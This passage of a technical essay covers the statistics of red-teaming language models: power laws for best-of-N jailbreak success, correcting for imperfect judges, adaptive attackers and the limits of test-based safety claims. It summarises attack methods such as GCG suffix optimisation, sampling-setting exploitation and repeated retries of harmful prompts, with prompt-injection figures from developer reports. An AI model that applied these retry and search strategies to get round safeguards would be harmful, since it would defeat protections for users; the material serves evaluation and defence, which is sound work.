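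1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

For one success in 50 attempts, the estimator gives exactly 20% at k = 10, while 1 − 0.98¹⁰ gives 18.3%. The estimator is unbiased for each prompt if the attempts are independent, and we average its results over the prompts. *Cortex* also specifies that an attack that adapts over several steps counts as one trial, since its steps are not independent attempts.

### Why the unbroken share follows a power law

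If every prompt had the same success rate, the share still unbroken after k attempts would be (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially. When the rates follow a Beta(a,b) distribution, we average (1−p)^k over that distribution. This adds k to the exponent of 1−p, so the integral is another beta function:

unbroken share = B(a, b+k) / B(a,b) = [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] × [Γ(b+k)/Γ(a+b+k)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large k, the second ratio is close to k^(−a), which gives a power law:

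unbroken share ≈ [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] × k^(−a)

After k attempts, most unbroken prompts have success rates below about 1/k. The beta density of the success rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) near zero, so the share of prompts with rates that low is proportional to (1/k)^a. If a is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halves the unbroken share.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already given this explanation for power laws that researchers had observed in both problem solving and jailbreaking. The paper attributes these power laws to the lower tail of the distribution of success rates, so the rest of the distribution need not follow a beta distribution.

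### Predicting many attempts from few

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the power law to predict success within many attempts from a much smaller test. They fit a beta-binomial model to the number of successes for each harmful request. Their preferred formula starts from the success rate S_n observed within n attempts and uses the fitted a to extend it to N attempts:

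S_N = 1 − (1 − S_n) × (n/N)^a

They tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, using 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at every request to establish the true rates. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request and used them to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, though the paper's introduction gives 1.25.

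The comparison method had an average error of 12.04 points. It estimates a separate success rate for each request and puts it into 1 − (1−p_i)^N. This method understates the risk because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated rate of zero. A request with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000. Feng and colleagues do not compare their method with the formula that uses one average rate for all requests, which overstates the risk.

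In one of the combinations with GPT-4.1-mini as the target, the true rate was 75.2%. The new method predicted 74.3% and the comparison method predicted 63.4%. In the worst case, the new method predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Its average error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request instead of 100, and 1.3 points with 200.

The fitted values also show why a single-attempt rate can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had an a of 0.16 and a fitted average rate of 27%, and another had an a of 0.37 and an average of 15%. The second overtook the first by the 15th attempt, and within 1,000 attempts it succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first. A larger a means that the unbroken share falls faster. (A remark in the paper states the reverse, but its own formula contradicts it.)

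New prompts are always better than repeats for estimating an average rate, but some repeats are needed to learn how the rates are distributed. In a simulation with a budget of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated *a* most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

The method has several limitations when used to support a safety claim. It underestimated the true rate in nine of the 12 combinations, a tendency Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The beta distribution passed their test of fit in nine combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. They suspect it failed because too many requests had rates near 0 or 1. They used only one set of requests and two target models, both well behind the frontier in 2026.

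The reported errors also apply to more attempts at the *same* 159 requests. If the true rate within 1,000 attempts is 75%, an estimate from a new sample of 159 requests would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, even if the tester could measure that rate perfectly for each request. The proposed confidence interval for the preferred formula includes the uncertainty about a but treats S_n as known, so it omits this variation. A later section covers the separate problem of predicting how untried prompts will behave.

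The beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed, because it assigns zero probability to a rate of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a share π of requests is unbreakable and the success rate levels off at 1−π. But 100 attempts per request are too few to estimate π reliably, for the same reason that a short test with no successes can't show that p is exactly zero.

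### What developers report

Few developers publish success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in mid-2026. Anthropic reported results for repeated attempts at prompt injection, OpenAI gave a single score, and neither Google nor Meta reported results for repeated attempts.

We can check the formula that treats all targets as alike against the published figures. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so the rows should not be used to rank the models.

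| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Reported success | 1 − (1−p̄)^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The formula's estimates are too high in every row, as Jensen's inequality predicts. A beta distribution can also give estimates that are too high. With a = 1 and b = 20.3, it gives 4.7% for one attempt on Opus 4.5 and 33.0% for ten, close to the reported figures, but 83% for 100 attempts, where the reported figure is 63%. The gap could arise because some targets are unbreakable or because the attempts are not independent.

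Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports how often attacks succeeded within 15 attempts on a prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier on Security points out that a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes.

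Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded against 2.0% of targets within 15 attempts, but this does not determine how often a single attempt succeeds. If all targets were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the single-attempt rate would be 0.13%, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at each target would succeed against 74% of them. If every attempt succeeded against 2% of targets and none succeeded against the rest, the single-attempt rate would be 2.0%, and the same attacker would still succeed against only 2% of targets.

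## What if the judge of success makes mistakes?

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. The bank's tester could read 200 replies, but few organisations can pay someone to read 10,000, so large tests usually use a program or another language model as the judge. Such a judge can flag a harmless reply as a disclosure or miss a real one. When real disclosures are rare, most of the flags can be false alarms even if the judge rarely flags a harmless reply.

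### Correcting the observed rate

A judge's sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it flags a reply when the attack has succeeded. Its specificity (Sp) is the probability that it doesn't flag a reply when the attack has failed. Estimating either one requires a reference for the truth, usually the verdict of careful human readers, although readers can disagree about what should count as success.

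The judge flags a successful attack with probability p × Se and a failed one with probability (1−p)(1−Sp). The expected share of flagged replies, f, is therefore:

f = p·Se + (1−p)(1−Sp)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

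Suppose the bank sends 10,000 attack prompts and the judge, which has a sensitivity of 90%, flags 200 of the replies (2%). The corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0% |
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 99.5% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 2.2% |

With a specificity of 98%, we would expect 200 flags even if every attack had failed. The Wilson interval for the flagged share is only 1.7% to 2.3%, so uncertainty about specificity matters far more than sampling error. Sending a million prompts would make the interval ten times narrower but would not change the table.

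The two kinds of error cancel when the true failure rate p equals (1−Sp)/(2−Se−Sp). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected rate is too high on average for any p below this value. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the value is 9.1%, so such a judge will overstate the failure rate of almost any system that a bank would consider releasing.

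The bank can remove the false alarms by having someone read the flagged replies. At £2 each, reading 200 replies costs £400, compared with £20,000 for all 10,000. Reading only the flagged replies won't find the disclosures that the judge missed.

### When the judge misses real failures

If a judge has a sensitivity of 20% and raises no false alarms, a system that fails 5% of the time appears to fail 1% of the time. After 200 trials without a flag, the exact upper bound of 1.49% applies to the rate of flagged trials, f, instead of the true failure rate, p. Since f is at least p times the sensitivity, the upper bound on p is 1.49% divided by the sensitivity, which is 1.7% for a sensitivity of 90% and 7.4% for a sensitivity of 20%.

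*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, describes a batch in which a model judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct for these misses, because with f = 0 its numerator is Sp − 1, which is never positive. The study's estimate of the judge's sensitivity, about 0.2, is the share of defect *patterns* the judge caught, not the share of individual defects, so the study treats its corrections for other batches as rough orders of magnitude.

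The bank could look for missed disclosures by reading a random sample of unflagged replies. But these disclosures are rare too, so the rule of three applies again. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged replies contain a disclosure, it would have to read about 3,000 of them and find none.

### Uncertainty about the judge

The bank has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a validation sample, a set of replies that both the judge and human readers have labelled. Suppose this sample contains m₁ successful attacks and m₀ failed ones. Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published an interval in 2014 that accounts for the size of both groups, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. It uses this approximate variance for the corrected rate:

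[f(1−f)/n + (1−p)² Sp(1−Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1−Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The first term in the numerator is the sampling error of the test. The other two are the errors in the estimated specificity and sensitivity.

Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 failed attacks in the validation sample and caught 18 of 20 successful ones. The corrected rate is 1.1%, with a standard error of 0.39 percentage points. An unlimited number of test prompts would reduce the standard error only to 0.36 points, because most of it comes from estimating the judge's specificity. The Lang–Reiczigel interval, which adds a few artificial successes and failures as Agresti and Coull do, runs from 0.3% to 2.0%. If we treated the judge's error rates as known, the interval would run from 0.8% to 1.5%.

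Some published methods treat the judge's error rates as known. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out that the Clopper–Pearson, Sterne and Blaker intervals make this assumption when analysts adapt them to imperfect tests. Rogan and Gladen's interval does not, but it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

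Another approach is to resample the judge's error rates along with the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with a judge that decides whether two peer-review comments are similar. The judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%), so the study sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. The exact interval for that false-positive rate runs from 0.7% to 9.0%, so the cut-off is very uncertain.

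Sensitivity is harder to estimate when attacks rarely succeed. If p is 1%, a random validation sample of 200 replies contains only two successful attacks on average. Even if the judge catches both, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 16% to 100%. After 200 trials without a flag, we can get an upper bound on p by dividing a 97.5% upper bound on f by a 97.5% lower bound on the sensitivity, which keeps the total chance of error within 5%. This bound is 11.6% if the judge caught 2 of 2 successful attacks in validation, and 2.7% if it caught 18 of 20.

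Finding 20 successful attacks by random sampling would take about 2,000 human labels. The bank could instead collect disclosures from older versions of its assistant. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common successes are. But the judge must be as accurate on the old disclosures as on new ones.

### Combining machine and human labels

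Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. It takes the judge's average over N replies and adds a correction from m others that people have also labelled, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ judge + (1/m) Σ (human − judge)

The second term estimates the judge's net error. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the human-labelled replies are a random sample from the same distribution as the rest.

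A later version, PPI++, lets the analyst decide how much weight, λ, to give the judge:

p̂ = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the N replies − judge's rate on the m replies)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge.

Suppose the judge flags 2% of 10,000 replies, and people label another 1,000. They find 11 successful attacks. The judge flagged 10 of these, along with 10 failed attacks. Every method below then estimates p at 1.1%, but the standard errors differ.

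| Method | Standard error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.33 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.40 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.36 |
| PPI++ with the best weight, λ = 0.45 | 0.25 |

Two of the three methods that use the judge give less precise estimates than the human labels alone, because half of the judge's flags are false alarms. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no labels.

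Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a machine judge must be for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to beat human labels alone, assuming unlimited machine labels and equal sensitivity and specificity. Both must be at least 85% if p is 50%, and at least 99% if p is 1%. A machine judge therefore saves the least human work when failures are rare.

The methods also differ in what they assume about the human-labelled sample. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if the success rate in that sample differs from the rate in the test. A bank that adds old disclosures to its sample should therefore use Rogan–Gladen.

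*Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops tests for release decisions that check whether a failure rate is below a chosen threshold when the judge is imperfect.

### How accurate are model judges?

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight judges on 1,040 replies from two Llama models under an attack that appends optimised text to the prompt. Human readers counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. The table gives rates for four of the judges, calculated from their published errors.

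| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 85% | 97.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 98.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 99.4% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 95.5% | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation came within one percentage point of the human rate, but only because its errors nearly canceled. It missed 35 of the 48 successes and flagged 45 failed attacks. Llama Guard 3 was much more accurate, but if only 1% of attacks had succeeded, it would have flagged 2.9% as successes. The measured rate also depends on the scoring rule. When one judge rated replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

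*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two human-labelled sets of 400 and 330 replies. The best judge, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes in the first set and 3.9% in the second. Another judge was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes. The second set leaves out refusals, which are easier to label, so judges would probably wrongly flag a smaller share of failed attacks in an ordinary test.

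*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The study ran five attacks on four open models and used one judge to select apparent successes. People labeled 6,642 of these, and only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. On a balanced subset of 2,746 replies, four other judges did little better than chance.

The first judge had already removed the replies it considered safe, including most plain refusals, so the others saw mainly difficult cases, and these figures don't describe how the judges would perform on a whole test. The design also provides no way to count the successes the first judge missed. The study corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes. This removes false alarms, but the result estimates p × Se, so it is too low if the judge misses any successes.

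False alarms are especially damaging when a test counts an attack as successful if any one of many attempts succeeds. A judge with 98% specificity and independent errors has an 87% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 100 failed attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

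### When the errors differ between systems

When the same judge labels both systems in a comparison, its errors cancel out only if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail against half of all attacks, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed attacks, so the expected observed success rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the expected rate is 60%. More trials would only make this false difference look more certain.

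Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. Attacks can cause the same problem if they produce garbled replies that the judge misclassifies. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack.

Applying the same correction to both systems can make the comparison worse. Fiedler compared two models on biology exam questions, where the first was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second. Based on the judge's uncorrected scores, the first model appeared 12.7 points less accurate. After a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models, it appeared 33.0 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 49.3 to 19.4 points less accurate. The judge's Youden's J was only 0.09 for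 the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the assumed rates.

Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead. PPI++ gave the right direction but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value. The data were exam answers, and Fiedler chose the subject as an example of failure, so the errors may differ in size on tests for harmful output. Fiedler advises testers to report sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals for each model, and to make a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models.

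## What does a success rate mean when the attacker searches?

The binomial model treats each attack as a random draw from the target distribution, but real attackers choose what to send. Suppose only a million prompts are possible. Ten of them always make the bank's assistant disclose another customer's details, and the rest never do. For a random prompt, p is 0.001%. A tester who sends 3,000 random prompts finds none of the ten with probability 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰, or 97%, and can then report an upper bound of 0.1%. That bound is correct for random prompts, but a thief who searches for and finds one of the ten will succeed every time he sends it.

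The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on how much they learn from the failed ones. Random guessing takes 100,000 attempts on average. If each reply revealed which half of the remaining prompts contained one that works, 20 attempts would be enough to search a million prompts, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Real replies reveal much less, but an attacker who sees the assistant start to comply and then stop knows that a similar prompt is worth trying.

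Working prompts also spread. If the pilot version's 10,000 attacks a year were random draws from the million prompts, we would expect 0.1 disclosures a year. If one thief posts a working prompt online and 1% of attacks copy it, we would expect 100 a year from the same assistant, because the target distribution has changed.

### Three quantities

Let f(x) be the probability that the assistant fails when it receives input x. A claim about "the failure rate" may refer to any of these quantities:

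- **The failure rate in ordinary use** is Σ Q(x) f(x), where Q(x) is the share of ordinary inputs that are x.
- **The success rate of an attack procedure** is the probability that a specified method of attack, with a specified budget, reaches its goal.
- **The worst case** is the highest success rate that any attack could achieve. For a single input, it is the largest value of f(x).

The table gives their values in the example, on the simplifying assumption that ordinary users send random prompts.

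| Quantity | Value | What sampling can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in ordinary use | 0.001% | Upper and lower bounds |
| Success rate of 1,000 random attempts | 1% | Upper and lower bounds |
| Success rate of the 20-step search | 100% | Upper and lower bounds |
| Worst case | 100% | A lower bound only |

A tester can use sampling to bound the failure rate in ordinary use and the success rate of an attack procedure, because each is defined by a distribution the tester can draw trials from. The worst case is a maximum over all attacks, so trials of some attacks give only a lower bound on it. The worst case is at least as bad as any attack the tester has tried, but an untried attack could be worse.

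To get an upper bound on the worst case, the tester must try every input or have an argument from outside the test, such as that an access control blocks the data. A tester can try a million prompts, but not all 10⁴⁰⁰ hundred-word sequences that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows.

### Minimax against an opponent

Wald's minimax rule, which the bank used to choose an acceptance limit, also guards against a worst case, but a different one. It solves:

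min over decision rules of [max over p of the expected loss]

Here p is unknown, but it is the same in the test and the later attacks. If p were high enough to do great harm, the test would probably reveal it. The bank could therefore limit its expected loss to about £1,360 by releasing only if there was at most one success in 200 trials.

An attacker who chooses after the release breaks this connection. The bank then faces a different problem:

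min over systems of [max over attacks of the expected loss]

The attack that maximises the loss may not resemble anything in the test, so the test results do not set an upper limit on the loss. Suppose the bank can choose between two assistants. Every prompt works 1% of the time on the first, while the second has the ten prompts that always work. The table shows the expected number of disclosures from 10,000 attacks.

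| Assistant | Random prompts | Everyone uses the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 1% of the time | 100 | 100 |
| Ten prompts in a million always work | 0.1 | 10,000 |

A test with random prompts would favour the second assistant by a factor of a thousand, but minimax against an opponent favours the first. Robbins objected to minimax because nature is not an opponent trying to make the statistician lose. That objection does not apply here, because a thief is trying to make the assistant fail.

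But this minimax rule assumes that the attacker already knows the best attack. Thieves who have to search with limited time and feedback may never find one of the ten prompts. A bank that planned for an all-knowing attacker would reject almost any language model. A more useful question is usually how well an attack procedure works with stated resources.

### A whole attack as one trial

One reply to the objection is that the tester can count a whole attack as a single trial. The attacker may search and adapt freely during the attack, and the tester records only whether the attacker reached its goal.

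Suppose the tester draws 60 goals at random from a list of things that thieves might want. For each goal, a fresh copy of an attack program can send the assistant up to 500 messages. Messages within a run are highly dependent, but the 60 outcomes can still be independent trials with a common p. If no run succeeds, the exact upper bound on the procedure's success rate is 4.9%.

The binomial model applies only if each run starts from the same state. Later runs are more likely to succeed if the program carries lessons over from earlier ones, and less likely if the bank blocks accounts after suspicious messages. The tester must also fix the budget in advance, instead of allowing extra messages when a run seems close to success. In AISI's evaluation, later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so even complete runs were not independent.

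Real thieves do learn from one attempt to the next, so a bank might want its test to include that learning. It can make each trial larger, for example by hiring five separate teams and giving each a month. If all five fail, the exact upper bound on the success rate is 45%. More realistic trials take longer and cost more, so the bank can run fewer of them.

Even a well-designed test covers only the procedure that the tester ran. In the example with a million prompts, suppose the program sends 500 random prompts. Its success rate is 0.5%, so there is a 74% chance that 60 runs would all fail. The bound of 4.9% would be correct for this program, but the 20-step search would succeed every time against the same assistant. Doubling the number of messages or switching to a newer attacking model also creates a new procedure with its own p.

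Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about harm rates in general. A rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as well as on the model under test. Kaur then works out how much evidence a failed attack provides. Let q₁ be the procedure's success rate against a dangerous system and q₀ its success rate against an acceptable one. After n independent runs without a success, the likelihood ratio is:

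((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ

Suppose single prompts succeed 1% of the time against a dangerous system and 0.5% of the time against an acceptable one. If 520 prompts all fail, the result favours the acceptable system by a factor of 14. If a stronger procedure succeeds 50% of the time against the dangerous system and 25% against the acceptable one, seven failed runs favour the acceptable system by a factor of 17. A procedure that succeeds half the time against both provides no evidence about which system the bank has. The strength of the evidence depends on how far the two rates differ, so a high attack success rate does not by itself make an attack a good test.

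But the tester must know q₁ and q₀. The bank could estimate them by running the procedure against older assistants whose failures it already understands, but a new assistant may not resemble either group.

### Choosing the best attack

Testers often try many attacks and report the most successful. Suppose the tester has 50 tricks, each with a true success rate of 5%, and tries each one 20 times. A given trick has a 1.6% chance of succeeding four or more times, which would be an observed rate of at least 20%. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is:

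1 − 0.984⁵⁰ ≈ 55%

On average, the best trick shows a success rate of 18%, nearly four times its true rate of 5%. An ordinary confidence interval does not account for choosing the best trick after testing. With 4 successes in 20 trials, the exact 95% interval runs from 5.7% to 43.7%, which excludes the true rate. An interval for the best trick contains its true rate in only about 45% of such experiments.

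The tester can fix this by using the first trials only to choose a trick, then discarding them and running fresh ones. If the tester sends the chosen trick 200 more times, we expect about 10 successes. The exact interval for 10 successes runs from 2.4% to 9.0%, and its coverage is again at least 95% because the new results did not influence the choice.

A tester who cannot run more trials can divide the permitted 5% error among the tricks. With 50 tricks, each bound is allowed a 0.1% chance of being too low. If a trick has no successes in 20 trials, its upper bound rises from 13.9% to 29%. The probability that any of the 50 bounds is too low is then at most 5%, so the tester can choose whichever trick looks worst and still report a valid bound.

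Fresh trials may also need to use new goals. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish an attack's success rate on the prompts used to develop it from its success rate on new ones. GPTFuzzer, a program that generates jailbreak templates, reports the success rate of its single best template on the same prompts it used to find that template. An attacker with a new request should expect a lower rate, because some of the template's advantage may be specific to those prompts.

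Selection can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a developer builds ten versions of an assistant that each fail against 5% of attacks, and tests each version with 20 attacks. There is a 99% chance that at least one version will have no failures. A developer who releases that version and reports its test result would be claiming an improvement that doesn't exist. The same thing happens when a developer fixes the faults that a set of attacks exposed and then retests the system with the same attacks.

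### When can two success rates be compared?

In a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each attack success rate measures its underlying probability well.

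To define that probability, they use a threat model that specifies what counts as success, the distribution of the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. The tester must also decide how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single outcome. Two studies can use the same goals and the same judge and still measure different things if one counts a single attempt and the other counts the best of several hundred.

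Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and GCG had 31%. GCG adds a string of characters to the prompt and improves it over 500 steps. The researchers generated one reply with the final string and scored it. For Generation Exploitation, they left the prompt unchanged and sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words. A program then chose the most promising of the 392 replies for each goal and passed it to the judge.

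If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on one attempt, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. The published figures therefore do not show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a more even comparison would also give GCG 392 chances, by scoring replies to 392 of the 500 strings it produces during its search.

They then tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. Using two Llama 2 chat models, they drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of the 49 settings. The success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the replies became more random. At more random settings, many prompts worked less often, but more of them had some chance of working, which matters most to an attacker who can retry the same prompt.

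In another experiment, they took the 160 prompts from a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one unchanged 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, with very random sampling. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the published comparison had reached 88%, with a margin of error of four points, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. But the experiment gives good reason to doubt any claim that a jailbreak works if its developers have not compared it with the same number of attempts using the unchanged prompt.

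The conditions also apply to comparisons within one study. Some researchers report that a model is more vulnerable in one category of harm than in another. Chouldechova and colleagues object that nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts, so those in one category may be much harder than those in another. The comparison would make sense if the prompts in each category were samples of what users send, because the rates would then describe the model's behaviour in real use.

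Measurement can fail even when the two probabilities are comparable, either because the prompts don't represent the attacker's goals or because the judge's error rates differ between systems. Using the same procedure for both systems doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer has trained a new version on a public set of test prompts, attack success rates on that set are no longer comparable between the old and new versions. Different procedures can also be appropriate, for example when testers assess a system in both English and French.

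Responding to this paper and similar criticism, Kaur accepts the criticisms as "absolutely correct" but denies that they make safety benchmarks close to worthless. Chouldechova and colleagues did not claim that benchmarks are close to worthless, and they exempt from their criticism testing that only looks for examples of failure. Kaur therefore disagrees mostly with other readers' conclusions.

Kaur argues that a clean test can be strong evidence when failures would be common. With 520 prompts and the failure rates of 1% and 0.5% used above, Kaur calculates that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But at these rates we would expect 5.2 failures from the worse system and 2.6 from the better one, so a single failure also favours the better system. The calculation shows only that zero failures favour it more.

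Kaur agrees that when failures are rare, a test of practical size that finds none provides little evidence. Kaur's formulas assume a given distribution of trials, and Kaur treats its match with real use as a separate requirement. A tester can use the formulas to calculate how many trials a comparison needs, but they do not answer the objection that two studies may have measured different probabilities.

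### Hunting for faults or sampling ordinary use

Software engineers had a similar argument decades earlier. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two approaches. In debug testing, the tester chooses inputs that seem likely to cause failures, so that programmers can fix the bugs. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs from the distribution expected in ordinary use and waits for failures to appear. Supporters of Cleanroom, a development method, relied on operational testing and largely gave up debug testing. Boris Beizer wrote that this led to false confidence.

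Red teaming is a form of debug testing. Frankl and colleagues wrote that when testers pick inputs to cause failures, the share that do "bears no necessary relation to the failure probability in operational use". They still saw a possible use for debug testing, and compared testing approaches by how reliable the program is once programmers have fixed every failure the tests reveal.

Their model divides the inputs that cause failures into regions, each of which one repair would remove. Region i has a failure rate qᵢ, the probability that a random input from ordinary use falls in it, and a detection rate dᵢ, the probability that a debug test does. After T tests, region i survives debug testing with probability (1−dᵢ)^T and operational testing with probability (1−qᵢ)^T. The expected failure rates of the repaired program are:

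debug testing: Σ qᵢ(1−dᵢ)^T

operational testing: Σ qᵢ(1−qᵢ)^T

With a single region, debug testing is better whenever d is greater than q. With many regions, the result depends on which ones the tester tends to find. A debug tester may find many failures in regions that ordinary users almost never reach, but miss the region that causes most of the failures users encounter. Frankl and colleagues call this "the debugger's nightmare".

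In one of their examples, a program has one large region with a failure rate of 0.1% and 19 small ones with 0.01% each. The debug tester divides the tests equally among 20 parts of the program, each containing one region. A test in the part with the large region has a 5% chance of finding it, but the tester almost never finds the small regions.

| Number of tests | Expected failure rate after debug testing | After operational testing |
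|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290% | 0.290% |
| 400 | 0.226% | 0.250% |
| 1,318 | 0.193% | 0.193% |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Debug testing does better at first because it quickly finds the large failure region. After that it finds almost nothing, while operational testing gradually removes the small regions. The better method therefore depends on how many tests the developer can run, and the developer cannot calculate when operational testing overtakes debug testing without knowing the failure regions.

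Another example shows that a high detection rate can be misleading. A program has one region with a failure rate of 1% and five with 0.1% each, and the developer wants to reduce the total from 1.5% to 1% or less. Six debug tests, one in each part of the program, have a 50% chance of finding each small region and a 1% chance of finding the large one. They have a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, but only a 4.1% chance of reaching the target. Six operational tests are much less likely to find a failure (8.7%) but slightly more likely to reach the target (5.8%).

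Frankl and colleagues describe this example as somewhat contrived. Their model also assumes that every repair removes a whole region and creates no new failures. This assumption is doubtful for a language model, because extra training to stop one failure can change its replies to unrelated prompts.

A more basic difference is that ordinary users do not search for failures, so Frankl and colleagues could treat a failure that users hardly ever meet as unimportant. A thief attacking the bank may be looking for such a failure, and once the thief finds it, its rate in use is no longer small. Debug testing is therefore more valuable against attackers than in Frankl and colleagues' model, at least when testers search where attackers do.

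Debug testing can remove failures too rare for operational testing to find, but Frankl and colleagues point out that it cannot demonstrate how reliable the software is afterwards. Similarly, the bank can use red teaming to improve its assistant. To support an estimate of the assistant's failure rate afterwards, the bank needs a sample from a stated distribution, either of ordinary use or of complete attacks.

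### Residual risk when a fuzzer adapts

Fuzzing searches for faults automatically by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Engineers who have found no bug want to know the residual risk, the probability that the next input will reveal one. *STADS* (2018) treats this as the problem of an ecologist who has sampled part of a forest and wants to know how likely the next specimen is to belong to a new species. In software, the "species" are usually pieces of code that an input causes the program to run.

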